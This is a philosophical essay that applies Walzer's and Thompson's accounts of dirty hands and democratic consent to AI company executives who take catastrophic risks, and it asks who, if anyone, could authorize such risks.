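# Who could authorize catastrophic AI risk? Dennis Thompson's democratic account of dirty hands applied to AI companies

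## Dirty hands and the AI company leader

In moral and political philosophy, the problem of dirty hands concerns people, usually political leaders, who do what is right overall and still commit a real moral wrong by doing it. The usual example is a leader who lies, breaks a promise or kills to spare a community something worse. The worry goes back at least to Machiavelli, who wrote in the sixteenth century that rulers must learn "how not to be good". The modern debate took its name and most of its examples from a 1973 article by the American political theorist Michael Walzer.

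The heads of some artificial intelligence (AI) companies may be a new case of the dirty hands problem. They say that the technology they are building could end in catastrophe, and that they build it anyway because the alternatives are worse. Dennis Thompson, another political theorist, disagreed with Walzer and argued that a democratic leader who does wrong for the public good needs the citizens' consent. Executives are not accountable to an electorate, so it is far from obvious who could consent to what an AI company does. That question arises only if the executive's position resembles the one Walzer described.

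### Walzer's two cases

The phrase "dirty hands" comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer answered in *Political Action* (1973) that he did not think he could govern innocently. He argued that an act of government may be "exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms", meaning that it has the best consequences, and still leave the person who does it guilty.

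One of Walzer's cases is about getting power. A candidate known for his good character ought to win an election, but can do so only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party fixer who can deliver votes. In return, the candidate must grant school construction contracts over the next four years. He puts off his aides whenever they raise the matter. Walzer finds this reluctance uninteresting if it is only distaste for the boss, but the candidate may have reasons for it. Some supporters back him because they believe he would never make such a deal, and the deal is dishonest, so it corrupts both him and his relations with other people. Walzer thinks those of us who care about the election will still hope he makes the deal, and will want him in particular to make it precisely because he has scruples. Afterwards he will feel guilty, which for Walzer means he will believe he is guilty.

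The other case is about using power. A politician wins office on a promise to end a long colonial war, which he has always opposed, and travels to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels. He arrives during a terrorist campaign. Bombs hidden in apartment blocks across the city will explode within a day. A captured rebel leader probably knows where they are, and the politician's first decision is whether to have him tortured. The politician orders the torture, even though he believes torture is always wrong and said so often and angrily while running for office. *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze 2023), a survey of the debate, traces the example to Walzer's thinking about the French war in Algeria.

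Walzer argues that it is not enough for the politician to feel sad. St. Augustine's soldier kills in a just war with a heavy heart, but Augustine did not think such killing was wrong. Walzer's politician has done something he himself regards as a crime. His willingness to admit his guilt and bear it is the only evidence he can offer that he is both hard enough and good enough for politics.

The stakes in the two cases differ greatly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer later adopted a stricter view, holding that only something like a "supreme emergency", a threat to the survival of a whole community, could justify dirty hands. His example was the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. In an interview that Nick and de Wijze cite, he accepted that the threshold is lower in peacetime than in war. A danger to the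 whole of humanity would meet either threshold, so the AI case does not depend on whether one prefers Walzer's earlier or later view.

### Right and wrong at once

Nick and de Wijze take their short definition of dirty hands from the philosopher Michael Stocker: an act can be morally justified, even obligatory, and still be morally wrong. This is narrower than the everyday idea of a moral dilemma. It also differs from a dilemma in the philosophical sense, where the moral reasons against both courses are equally strong, because in a dirty-hands case the agent should take one course over the other. Stocker also requires that the act betray or violate people, principles or values, as torture violates the prisoner, so a bad outcome alone is not enough.

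Many philosophers think the definition is a plain contradiction, and they have two standard ways of getting rid of it.

A consequentialist judges acts by their results. On this view, if torturing the prisoner does less harm than any alternative, it is the right act and not wrong in any respect. Kai Nielsen, who called himself a weak consequentialist, argued that leaders in this position should choose the lesser of two evils, and that they may well feel guilty about it without being guilty.

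Walzer considers three versions of this reply. In the first, each decision stands alone and the leader simply weighs the options in front of him. Walzer answers that nobody's moral life is like that, because we share rules with other people and have to explain ourselves to them when we break one. The second version admits rules, but only as guidelines that summarize what past calculation has found useful. Walzer objects that someone who set aside a guideline for good reason could be proud of it, while people who break serious moral rules rarely are. They make excuses as well as offering justifications, and an excuse admits a fault. The third version grants that guilt is useful, since people who dread it will not break rules lightly. Walzer answers that someone convinced only that guilt is useful has no reason to believe he is guilty, and so will probably stop feeling guilty.

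He uses a firing squad to test the difference between feeling guilty and being guilty. Some of the rifles hold blanks, so no member knows whether he has killed anyone. If a member thinks the execution is right, the blanks spare him guilt he does not deserve. Another member believes the victim is innocent but joins the squad for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, he never held that belief seriously.

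All this is good evidence of how people think, but a consequentialist can still say that they think wrongly. Walzer has little reply except his conviction that we may have something to learn from popular morality.

The absolutist instead resolves the contradiction by denying that the act is right. On this view, morality forbids some acts, such as torture or the intentional killing of the innocent, whatever the consequences, so a leader who orders one simply does wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Augustine, Aquinas and Kant as holding such views. Walzer objects that a leader who refuses keeps his hands clean but may fail in the duties of his office. Some opponents of torture reply that the ticking-bomb scenario is a fantasy. Henry Shue allowed in the late 1970s that torture might be permissible in certain extreme circumstances, but he later criticized his own concession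 as a resort to "dreamland".

For anyone who accepts either denial, the AI executive's decision to go ahead poses no special puzzle, because it is simply right or wrong.

### Moral remainder

Defenders of the idea of dirty hands believe that a justified wrong leaves a moral remainder, which may be guilt, a debt or a duty of repair. In Walzer's account, a rule still stands when a leader breaks it for good reason, and the breach affects what he must do next. Walzer cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that the remainder may be a "duty to make reparations". De Wijze calls the fitting emotion "tragic-remorse", and thinks it motivates people to justify the act to those concerned and to repair the harm as far as they can.

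Walzer also wants a penalty that fits the crime and comes to an end, after which the politician's hands are as clean as human hands can be. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels object that it is wrong to punish people for doing what they had to do, or what we would have wanted them to do. Walzer himself concedes that he knows of no authority, short of the priest and the confessional, to whom we could entrust the punishment.

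### The AI companies' reasoning

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. There are no past cases from which to calculate this risk, so estimates are judgements. In September 2026, a senior researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). This is one person's opinion, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, the chance of human extinction would be about one in a hundred.

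Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 12 September 2026 that if a slowdown bought "even an extra year or two" and developers used it to advance alignment (roughly, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), they could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He gave no figure. By his estimate, then, much of the present risk comes from the speed of the work. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said they agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

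Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the company's reason for building a technology that it says might be one of the most dangerous in human history. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about it. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) drops the "if" and calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable".

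The executive's case is fairly similar to the torture case. Like Walzer's politician, the executive expects other people to cause a disaster and hopes to make it less likely by doing something that would be hard to defend in ordinary times. Stocker and de Wijze hold that dirty hands result from immoral circumstances that others have created. In the AI argument, careless rivals create those circumstances, provided they really are as careless and as hard to stop as claimed.

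The comparison fails in one respect, because the politician tortures one prisoner to protect other people from bombs, while the AI company exposes everybody to the same kind of catastrophe it hopes to prevent. The companies also do not speak as Walzer's politician would. Anthropic denies that its position is contradictory and describes it as "a calculated bet". A consequentialist could fully accept that description, since it presents the choice as the better one and admits no wrong.

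If the company does wrong, it wrongs the people who would suffer if the bet went badly. They can plausibly claim that nobody should risk their lives without their permission, even if the odds favour the bet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made roughly this complaint when he left the industry in September 2026. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). On this view, an executive who is right to go ahead still owes those people something. This moral remainder is unusual because the worst outcome would leave nobody for the company to make amends to.

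Philosophers dispute whether an executive can have dirty hands. Writers who follow Machiavelli limit the problem to politics, where public duties conflict with private conscience. Walzer allowed that people can also get their hands dirty in private life, and Stocker rejects limiting the problem to politics. Nick and de Wijze report that scholars have applied Walzer's model to medicine, policing and business.

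Jennifer Rubenstein's work on aid agencies suggests another doubt. In refugee camps in the Congo, armed factions exploited the agencies' food and medicine. The agencies contributed to great harms by staying, but would have abandoned people in need by leaving. Rubenstein thinks "dirty hands" is the wrong name for this, partly because the agencies did not themselves intend harm, and she proposes "spattered hands" instead. An AI company could say that its hands are only spattered too, since it intends no catastrophe. The best answer is that the company does intend to build the system that carries the danger, and knows that the danger falls on other people. That answer is open to challenge, but I will assume for the sake of argument that it holds, and that an executive can face a real dirty-hands choice.

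### "Who elected you?"

Early in his article, Walzer asks why people single out politicians from "the other entrepreneurs in an open society", who also hustle and lie. Part of his answer is that politicians rule over us and use violence. As rulers, they also take chances for our greater good that endanger some or all of us. Walzer grants that this is sometimes necessary, but thinks it reasonable to be a little frightened of anyone who seeks the power to do it every day. Politicians also claim to act on our behalf, "even in our name", while other entrepreneurs only cater to our interests.

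An AI executive is one of those other entrepreneurs. But by the companies' own account, the executive takes the sort of chance Walzer associated with rulers, and does so with the whole public's safety.

Amodei has come close to saying so. In a November 2025 interview with Anderson Cooper for CBS's *60 Minutes*, he described AI as an experiment and Anthropic as an attempt to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He also said that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

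Walzer's politician could point to the voters who put him in office, whatever they would have said about torture, but nobody elected Amodei or Altman. People can also empower somebody to act for them without an election, though, and Amodei's answer covers only what has happened so far. It leaves open whether any person, institution or public could authorize executives like these to take a catastrophic risk in the name of the people who would bear it.

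## What Thompson requires, and whether consent can do the work

Walzer writes mostly about the politician and his guilt. Thompson, in *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), objects that in a democracy this leaves out the citizens. In the book's opening chapter, "Democratic Dirty Hands", he complains that theorists "fail to appreciate the difference that democracy makes". They had taken their examples from princes, who broke ordinary morality for reasons of state, and later from revolutionaries like those in Sartre's play. A prince needed nobody's permission, and a revolutionary has at most a few comrades to ask, but an elected leader uses power that belongs to other people.

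His argument has four steps.

1. Officials in a democracy act in the citizens' name and by their consent.
2. When an official does something gravely wrong for the public good, that act needs the citizens' consent too.
3. An official who has this consent is not uniquely guilty, because the citizens share the guilt.
4. An official who lacks it commits a second wrong, against the democratic process, and also makes it harder to judge whether the original wrong was justified.

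Authorization, in this sense, is consent that makes an act one's own. Citizens give it directly or through representatives, and the official then acts in their name. The principals are the people in whose name someone acts and from whom that person's power comes.

In *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* (2014), de Wijze quotes Thompson, who calls the choice between acting with consent and acting without it "a further dilemma" for democratic officials. If Walzer's politician first won a law from parliament allowing torture to find hidden bombs, the torture would still wrong the prisoner, but the politician would not carry the guilt alone. If he instead kept the torture secret, he would deceive the voters, who would also lose the chance to ask whether the prisoner knew anything or whether the police could have found the bombs another way. Neither case fits Walzer's picture of a politician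 who is right to act and bears the guilt alone.

In his encyclopedia entry *Political Ethics*, Thompson (2018) is stricter than he was in 1987 about decisions that are not democratically legitimate. He calls such a decision "an abuse of power" and says we should not treat it as a moral dilemma at all. In his 1987 account, a leader who acted without consent committed two wrongs, but the first might still have been justified, a possibility he now rules out. But he also says that leaders with dirty hands act with the citizens' "implicit approval", which is a looser requirement because it is much easier to have than consent to a particular act.

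None of this applies directly to the head of a company. Thompson notes that similar problems occur in corporate roles, though he expects them to be rarer or milder there than in politics. An executive's power is delegated by owners and directors, not by citizens. Someone would therefore have to show who the principals are before anyone could use Thompson's argument to defend or condemn an AI company. But identifying them would be of little use if consent could not play the role Thompson gives it even for politicians.

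### What an election authorizes

C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands, doubts that citizens have consented to anything of the sort. We can give people authority to govern and still limit what they may do with it. A creditor who hires a debt collector has not agreed to let the collector torture the debtor, even if the debt is large and torture is the only way to recover it.

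Politics often involves higher stakes than debt collection, but Coady argues that very few political decisions are momentous enough to free politicians from the moral limits that bind a debt collector. His argument does not settle the AI case, where the stakes may include human extinction. But even there, the stakes affect whether the act is justified, not whether anybody agreed to it. A creditor who signed an ordinary contract would not have authorized torture, even if the debt were large enough to ruin a country.

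The philosopher David Archard tries to close the gap with two divisions of labour. The political one is that a community works better if some of its members govern. The moral one is that different roles carry different permissions and duties, so a ruler may do some things that a private person may not. Thompson similarly thinks that the duties of office may permit or even require officials to use force, lie, keep secrets and break promises. Coady can accept this and still hold that a role, even an authorized one, does not entitle anyone to use whatever means he thinks necessary to fulfil its purpose.

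In the 1987 chapter, Thompson makes the bolder claim that the official does wrong "not only in our name but on our principles". Coady complains that Thompson supports this with neither an argument nor a survey. Coady imagines leaders who torture an innocent child so that the child's parent will reveal where a bomb is. Many citizens would think this wrong however many lives it saved, while others would think it right and see nothing to feel guilty about. Neither group accepts the dirty-handed leader's principle that the torture is a grave wrong and that he should order it anyway.

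Coady also points out that acts of this kind are often illegal, or contradict the policies on which the leader won office. Walzer's politician is an awkward case for Thompson because the politician campaigned against torture, so it would be odd to say his voters had consented to it.

Thompson can answer part of this. As he stresses in his 2018 entry, democracies have to make decisions that bind everyone although citizens disagree about what is right. Consent to a decision therefore cannot mean that each citizen likes it. People who voted against a tax still owe it, because they had a say in the procedure that imposed it. In the same way, a minority that lost a vote on torture might have to accept that the state had authorized it, while still thinking it monstrous. But this reply works only if such a vote took place. It does not resolve the case of the debt collector, because an election chooses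 people and seldom settles what they may do in an emergency.

Sissela Bok's work on lying, which de Wijze cites, offers a better model. Bok accepts that police may deceive suspects to catch criminals if a democracy has debated the practice beforehand and regulated it by law. Voters do not approve each lie, but they or their representatives have approved lies of that kind, within limits. This is advance approval, meaning consent to an act or kind of act before anyone does it. Coady's objection does not apply to it. But if Coady is right, the "implicit approval" in Thompson's later entry is too weak to authorize a grave wrong, and something like Bok's prior debate must replace it.

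### Who shares the guilt

If citizens do consent, Thompson thinks they share the guilt. Martin Hollis, whom Coady quotes, likewise traced political authority back to "you and me" and concluded that "when their hands get dirty, so do ours." Archard thinks the public escapes some of the blame, because politicians choose the act, stand closer to it and can make their own errors of judgement. Eric Beerbohm, whose work Thompson cites, argues that citizens are more complicit in their governments' wrongs than people usually assume, and infers that they have greater obligations to take part in politics.

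In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's book, Dobel (1988) objects that a leader who can spread the blame over a whole society severely dilutes his own responsibility. Dobel finds this troubling in a book whose main theme is that individuals remain responsible for what governments do. In his next chapter, on "many hands" (the difficulty of finding out who is responsible when many officials contribute to a decision), Thompson himself rejects the practice of making everyone, and so no one, responsible. Dobel adds that leaders often shape the consent they receive. For example, Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, used his personal credibility to keep up support for the escalation of the Vietnam War. Dobel thinks the blame should stay on leaders who do that.

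Thompson can answer the charge of dilution. He says that an official with consent is not *uniquely* guilty, but such an official can still be fully guilty. Dobel reports Thompson's criterion as follows: a person is a cause of any outcome that would not have happened without his act or omission, and he is responsible for it unless he acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Many people can meet that criterion at once without reducing one another's responsibility. Ignorance is also a limited excuse. According to the 2018 entry, an official can be responsible for a mistake he did not foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson's example is the risk to safety when people have strong incentives to finish a job as fast as possible. The head of an AI company in a race could hardly claim not to know about that risk.

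Dobel's point about leaders who shape consent is harder to answer, because consent shaped that way may not have been worth anything. A public that approves a danger only because it trusts the person describing it has not thought about the danger for itself.

In a 2018 article that Coady discusses, de Wijze argues that all citizens, including those who opposed the decision, share the duty to make amends to its victims, perhaps by paying higher taxes. Nick (2019), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, objects that theorists of dirty hands tend to hold the entire public responsible, whatever part each person played. She argues that a citizen's share of responsibility depends on how far that citizen voluntarily contributed to the decision or to the wider democratic process.

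Coady suggests separating responsibility for a wrong from responsibility for repairing it. A dissenter may have done nothing wrong and still have a duty to help repair the harm, because she belongs to the community whose leaders caused it. This seems the best way to save de Wijze's conclusion. A country can then tax everyone to pay reparations for a war without implying that the people who marched against it are guilty.

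Consent can spread the guilt for a wrong, but it does not remove the victim's complaint. De Wijze observes that a politician who violates a moral principle with the citizens' express authority no longer undermines democracy by doing so, but may still have dirty hands in the ordinary sense. A prisoner whom the majority has voted to torture can complain just as much as one whom a leader tortures on his own initiative. For an AI company, consent of this sort could at most mean that others share its guilt, and only if they really agreed. Warning people of the danger, or asking the government for regulation that never arrives, would not be enough.

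### Acting without consent

Thompson claims that leaders who do not get consent wrong the citizens they bypass and also make the original wrong harder to judge. The second claim is less obvious. It rests on the idea that citizens of a democracy find out whether a drastic act was necessary by arguing about it in the open. A leader who hides the act deprives himself of critics and everyone else of the evidence. *In Defence of Democratic Dirty Hands* (Nick, 2019) describes how Maureen Ramsay supports this with John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. Mill held that anyone who silences a discussion assumes that he cannot be mistaken, and governments are often mistaken.

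Some critics go further than Thompson and deny that dirty hands have any place in a democracy. David Shugarman thinks "democratic dirty hands" is a contradiction in terms, like "free slave". A candidate who wins an election by corrupt deals attacks the process that is supposed to give him his authority. Nick's thesis reports that Shugarman also thinks philosophers have a romantic and dangerous picture of leadership, in which one "father-knows-best" figure makes the hard choices for everyone. Ramsay makes the more practical objection that dirty means will do democracy more harm than good, whatever the leader intends.

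The Canadian political scientist S. L. Sutherland shares this distrust of the lone leader, because people who decide alone, in a hurry and with poor information often misjudge which course will do the least harm. De Wijze counts her among those who think democratic dirty hands are impossible. Nick finds a milder view in her earlier work, where leaders may bypass public debate in an emergency as long as the debate takes place afterwards.

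De Wijze replies that democracy is not "a suicide pact". A government's most important duty is to protect its citizens, and a ruthless enemy may make it impossible to do that both openly and morally. He argues that committees, legislatures and even whole electorates could face this problem, not just a lone hero. They would face it, for instance, if they voted for a humanitarian intervention that they knew would bring heavy casualties and suffering to innocent people. He also points out that Shugarman concedes much of his own argument by allowing "defensible" dirty hands in self-defence, or when all other options have failed. Nick adds that people in a democracy hold several values that can conflict, so we should not expect democratic politics to be free of dirty hands.

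The charge of contradiction is convincing when the act attacks democracy itself, as buying an election does. It does not apply to a legislature that openly votes for something terrible. De Wijze is right about this, but he acknowledges that Thompson never denied that democratic leaders could have dirty hands. Thompson objects that a leader who bypasses the citizens wrongs them as well as the victim, even if deceiving them saves their democracy.

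De Wijze and Thompson would probably treat that leader differently. De Wijze is inclined, with some hesitation, to punish him but leave him in office, because he chose the lesser evil for the citizens' benefit. Under Thompson's 2018 formula, the leader has abused his power, which is normally a good reason to remove him.

An AI executive holds no public office to abuse, but Thompson's reasons still apply if a company exposes citizens to a grave danger without their agreement. They apply with more force if the company withholds the evidence citizens would need to judge the danger.

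### Secrecy and urgency

Leaders cannot always ask for consent before they act. Walzer's politician has no time to consult the voters, and a government that announced a secret operation would ruin it. De Wijze thinks that this often rules out prior consent, and that a leader may have to deny afterwards what he did. He quotes Richard Bellamy, who wrote that a democratic prince may have dirty hands but must wear "clean gloves". Hollis thought that citizens license their political agents to pursue the good, and that the agents can succeed only if they act "partly beyond our ken and our control".

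In his 2018 entry, Thompson accepts that leaders legitimately make some decisions in secret, so he does not demand full publicity. He asks how citizens can hold leaders accountable for those decisions. To judge whether a political deception is justified, he would consider how important its goal is, what the alternatives are, whom it deceives and how far it affects officials' other actions. He would also ask whether anyone could approve it in advance or discover it later.

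Thompson's 1987 chapter includes sections on reviewing, generalizing and mediating a decision. According to Dobel, Thompson wants procedures set beforehand to determine when secrecy is legitimate, limit how long it lasts and provide for oversight. He also wants officials to open the records afterwards, and to act only on reasons they could apply generally. Undercover policing shows how these requirements could work together. A legislature can debate the practice in public and limit it, a small committee can supervise it, and a court can examine a particular operation afterwards. Criminals learn nothing useful from the debate, and the officers know that someone will eventually review what they did.

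Accountability afterwards is the power of principals to learn what someone has done in their name, judge it, and punish, remove or correct whoever did it. Sutherland (1995), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Politics*, regards it as a much more serious test of a country's public life than the condition of a leader's soul. De Wijze suggests that a politician could justify himself to a select committee, stand trial, or reveal what he did and run for re-election. He warns that the politician's judges will need to know a great deal about the threat he faced, his intentions and the effects of what he did. He expects that some guilty leaders will escape punishment and that some whose hands are genuinely dirty will be punished unfairly.

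Reviewing a leader's decision afterwards cannot supply the consent that was missing when the leader acted. As Dobel points out, review comes only after the damage, and citizens who approve of a past act might have refused if asked beforehand. By the time of the review, they may already be enjoying the act's benefits or see no use in objecting. Review can still discipline leaders and improve the next decision. It works best alongside advance approval, when citizens have agreed to a kind of act within limits and can check whether the leader kept to them.

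Urgency is a weak excuse for AI companies, because they have spent years building increasingly powerful systems and discussing the dangers in public. Competition may make each new step feel urgent, but a company can still seek approval for the steps it already foresees. Secrecy is a better excuse, because a company has trade secrets and may have security reasons for hiding how its models work. Even so, it could tell people how dangerous it thinks a system is without revealing how to build one.

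### Principals and victims

So far, the people whose consent matters have been the citizens, but leaders often harm people who are not citizens. Suppose the president of a democracy orders an air strike on a missile factory in another country after the legislature has debated and approved it. The president knows the bombs will kill about two hundred people who live near the factory and have nothing to do with missiles.

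Thompson mentions a similar case, in which a president may be morally obligated to order military action while foreseeing that civilians will die. On his account, the citizens are the principals, and their consent, which the legislature gives for them, authorizes the strike. The people near the factory are victims, whose permission is not required but to whom, or to whose families, the citizens and the state owe compensation.

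Dobel welcomes this shift of attention from the leader's guilt to the victims' claims. He also passes on a warning that majorities may not sympathize with those claims. The United States took more than forty years to rectify the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, though many of the victims were its own citizens.

A stronger rule would require the people who bear the consequences of an act to authorize it. Under this rule the air strike is unauthorized, however large the majority in the legislature, because the people near the factory had no vote there and nobody who spoke for them agreed. This rule extends Thompson's view, and he does not argue for it in the chapter or the entry. It comes from elsewhere in democratic theory. Shugarman draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, whom Nick quotes as saying that everyone affected by social institutions "must have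 a share in producing and managing them". Political theorists use the term "all-affected principle" for the general idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

Consent has a different effect under each rule. When principals consent, the act becomes theirs and they share the guilt, but the victims can still complain. A victim who freely consents may have nothing left to complain of. For example, a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation cannot say that the surgeon wronged her just by cutting her open. So if everyone who would bear the consequences really agreed, the leader might not have dirty hands at all. That makes the stronger rule attractive, but needing everyone's agreement also makes it very hard to satisfy.

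One objection is that the rule would paralyse governments. The factory's neighbours would refuse consent, and so would its managers, and a country could hardly defend itself if it needed its enemies' permission. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a study of nuclear weapons and democracy, faces a similar problem. It concludes that no "sufficiently inclusive demos", or body of citizens, could control a nuclear war, so nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, although governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic.

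A defender of the stronger rule could accept all this. The factory's managers may have forfeited their claim to a say by helping to prepare an attack, though the neighbours have not. And the rule only determines who can authorize an act, so a country might be right to bomb the factory even if no one could authorize it on the neighbours' behalf, but it could not claim that the neighbours had agreed.

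With AI, who could authorize a risk depends heavily on which rule we choose. Risk-bearers are the people who would suffer if a risk turned into harm, whether or not they are anybody's principals. If only the consent of one country's citizens counted, their legislature might be able to authorize a company to take the risk. Under the stronger rule, somebody would have to consent on behalf of all the risk-bearers, wherever they live.

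There are two reasons to prefer the stronger rule. First, the complaint that AI companies gamble with other people's lives comes from the people who bear the risk, and it does not depend on where an executive's power comes from. Second, an executive's power comes mostly from investors, so applying Thompson's own rule to a company unchanged would have the strange result that investors could authorize a danger to everybody else.

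### Five tests

Thompson's argument and the objections to it suggest five tests for any person or body that might authorize a grave wrong or a grave danger. The list is a reconstruction, since Thompson gives none himself, and the test about risk-bearers is stricter than his own account.

1. *It acts for the risk-bearers.* The people in danger must be among those for whom the authorizer speaks, either because they take part themselves or because they have a representative. This comes from the stronger rule. Thompson would be satisfied with an authorizer who acted for the principals.

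2. *It is informed.* Thompson thinks that a leader who deceives citizens damages their ability to judge what he does. An authorizer therefore has to know what the people asking for approval know about the danger, including the evidence against going ahead. If secrecy is necessary, a smaller body can see the evidence on the others' behalf.

3. *It approves something specific.* This is the lesson of Coady's debt collector. The authorizer need not approve every single act, any more than a legislature approves every lie that an undercover officer tells, but it has to approve a definite kind of act and set limits.

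4. *It is free to refuse.* Dobel's doubts about consent that comes only after the event, or that leaders shape for themselves, belong here. A refusal also has to make a difference. An executive who says that the technology will arrive whatever anyone decides is asking for a consent that changes nothing.

5. *It can revoke its approval and call people to account.* Sutherland and de Wijze both insist on judgement after the event. The power to revoke matters because people learn more about a danger as they go along, and may no longer want what they once accepted.

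The voters who elected Walzer's politician could have refused him and can vote him out, but they knew nothing about the torture and approved nothing like it. A law passed beforehand could have fixed both problems. The legislature that approved the air strike may come much closer to meeting Thompson's requirements. If its members saw honest intelligence, debated this particular strike, could have voted against it and can question the president later, it falls short only because it did not act on behalf of the people near the factory. More debate at home would not make it their representative.

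## Consenting to a risk instead of an act

Writers on dirty hands mostly discuss harms that are certain or nearly certain, as when Walzer's politician knows that the prisoner will suffer. Their arguments may not carry over to the head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model knowing only that people may suffer. If a risk wrongs nobody unless it leads to harm, an executive whose model happens to harm no one has done nothing that anyone needed to authorize.

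### Risks that come to nothing

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of killing someone could still violate a right not to be killed. If any chance violates it, nobody may drive a car. A cut-off of one in a million would be more practical, but the idea of a right doesn't explain why the line should fall there and not at one in ten million. Nozick also considered letting people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they hurt. He saw that this would not be enough for harms that people fear even when they expect full compensation.

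Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), doubted that people have a right against risk as such. She imagined a man who flips his light switch, as he does every evening. Through a freak series of coincidences, this causes an electrical flash next door that badly burns his neighbour. The man could not have known and is not to blame, but Thomson thought he had infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed. If people have claims only against being harmed, a driver who races through a village and hits nobody has infringed no one's claim, even if he was reckless.

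David McCarthy replied in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) that people do have a right not to have risks imposed on them, though strong enough reasons can override it. John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) offers an account of what the villagers lose, comparing imposing a risk to laying a trap on someone's path. A walker who never steps on the trap is unhurt, but she has one fewer safe route and so less freedom to shape her own life. It is hard to see what she loses, though, if she would never have gone that way. This objection is weaker for a risk of extinction, because nobody can take another route around it.

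Contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle permitting it, ask whether one can justify a risk to each person who bears it. In *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), James Lenman argues that someone who exposes others to a small danger should be able to tell each of them that he was trying to keep them safe and took reasonable precautions.

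In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a one in 1,000 chance of death. About a thousand children would die, and afterwards each of them would have a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp. Frick thinks we should judge the choice by each child's prospects beforehand, when the second vaccine is the better bet for all of them.

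An AI company would struggle to satisfy either of them. A company that does not take the extra time Amodei wants for safety work cannot easily claim to have taken reasonable precautions, unless its rivals really leave it no choice. Under Frick's approach, the answer differs from person to person. A dying patient might gain from an AI that speeds up medical research, while a healthy child could lose seventy years of life.

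Even if Thomson is right, the executive still has to ask for consent before the release. He cannot know beforehand whether it will cause a catastrophe, and if it does, he will have infringed the claims of everyone alive.

### Eight billion vetoes

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close family members as a bridge begins to open ahead. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes at a one percent risk of killing everyone in the car.

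Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. Altman's decision involved far more than four lives, and nobody could reliably estimate the probability of disaster. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives might be at risk. Häggström thinks all these differences oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver. Even if a new model brings much larger benefits than five minutes saved, those benefits give people a reason to consent but don't justify leaving them out of the decision.

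The obvious way to ask everyone affected for consent comes from medicine, where informed consent means that a patient understands a treatment and is free to refuse it. Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Häggström discusses, thinks that anything less than an individual veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". But if everyone affected has a veto, one refusal among eight billion people stops the project. Häggström concludes that such a rule would have halted technological progress. It would also cover ordinary acts. He notes that wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War, so the chance that crossing a street will set off a global catastrophe is not quite zero.

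Scott Aaronson's 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* argues that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s raised its cost and forced the world to burn more fossil fuels. Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, thinks the campaigners did great damage while feeling sure that they were saving the world. If he is right, vetoing a dangerous technology can also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

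Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, raises the same problem. Häggström calls it perhaps the closest analogy to advanced AI in the literature on consent, because it too could affect virtually everyone. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong distinguishes explicit consent from implied consent, which people show by their conduct, and from hypothetical consent, which they would give under suitable conditions. Both alternatives avoid the veto, but neither helps an AI company much. Using a chatbot does not imply agreement to a risk of extinction, and people who never use one bear the same risk. If a company claims that reasonable people would agree, it is arguing that the risk is justified, which does not give it anyone's permission.

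Hansson has proposed a different standard, under which one may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic arguably qualifies, since people who might be run over also travel by road and eat food that lorries deliver. AI could qualify if its benefits were large and widely shared. But someone would still have to decide whether the exchange was fair, and the companies are poor judges of that.

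Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent fits such projects badly, but that the companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" from the general population. He argues that even a successful outcome would disrupt the labour market and transform society, so the companies would need consent even if nobody feared extinction. Proper consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met.

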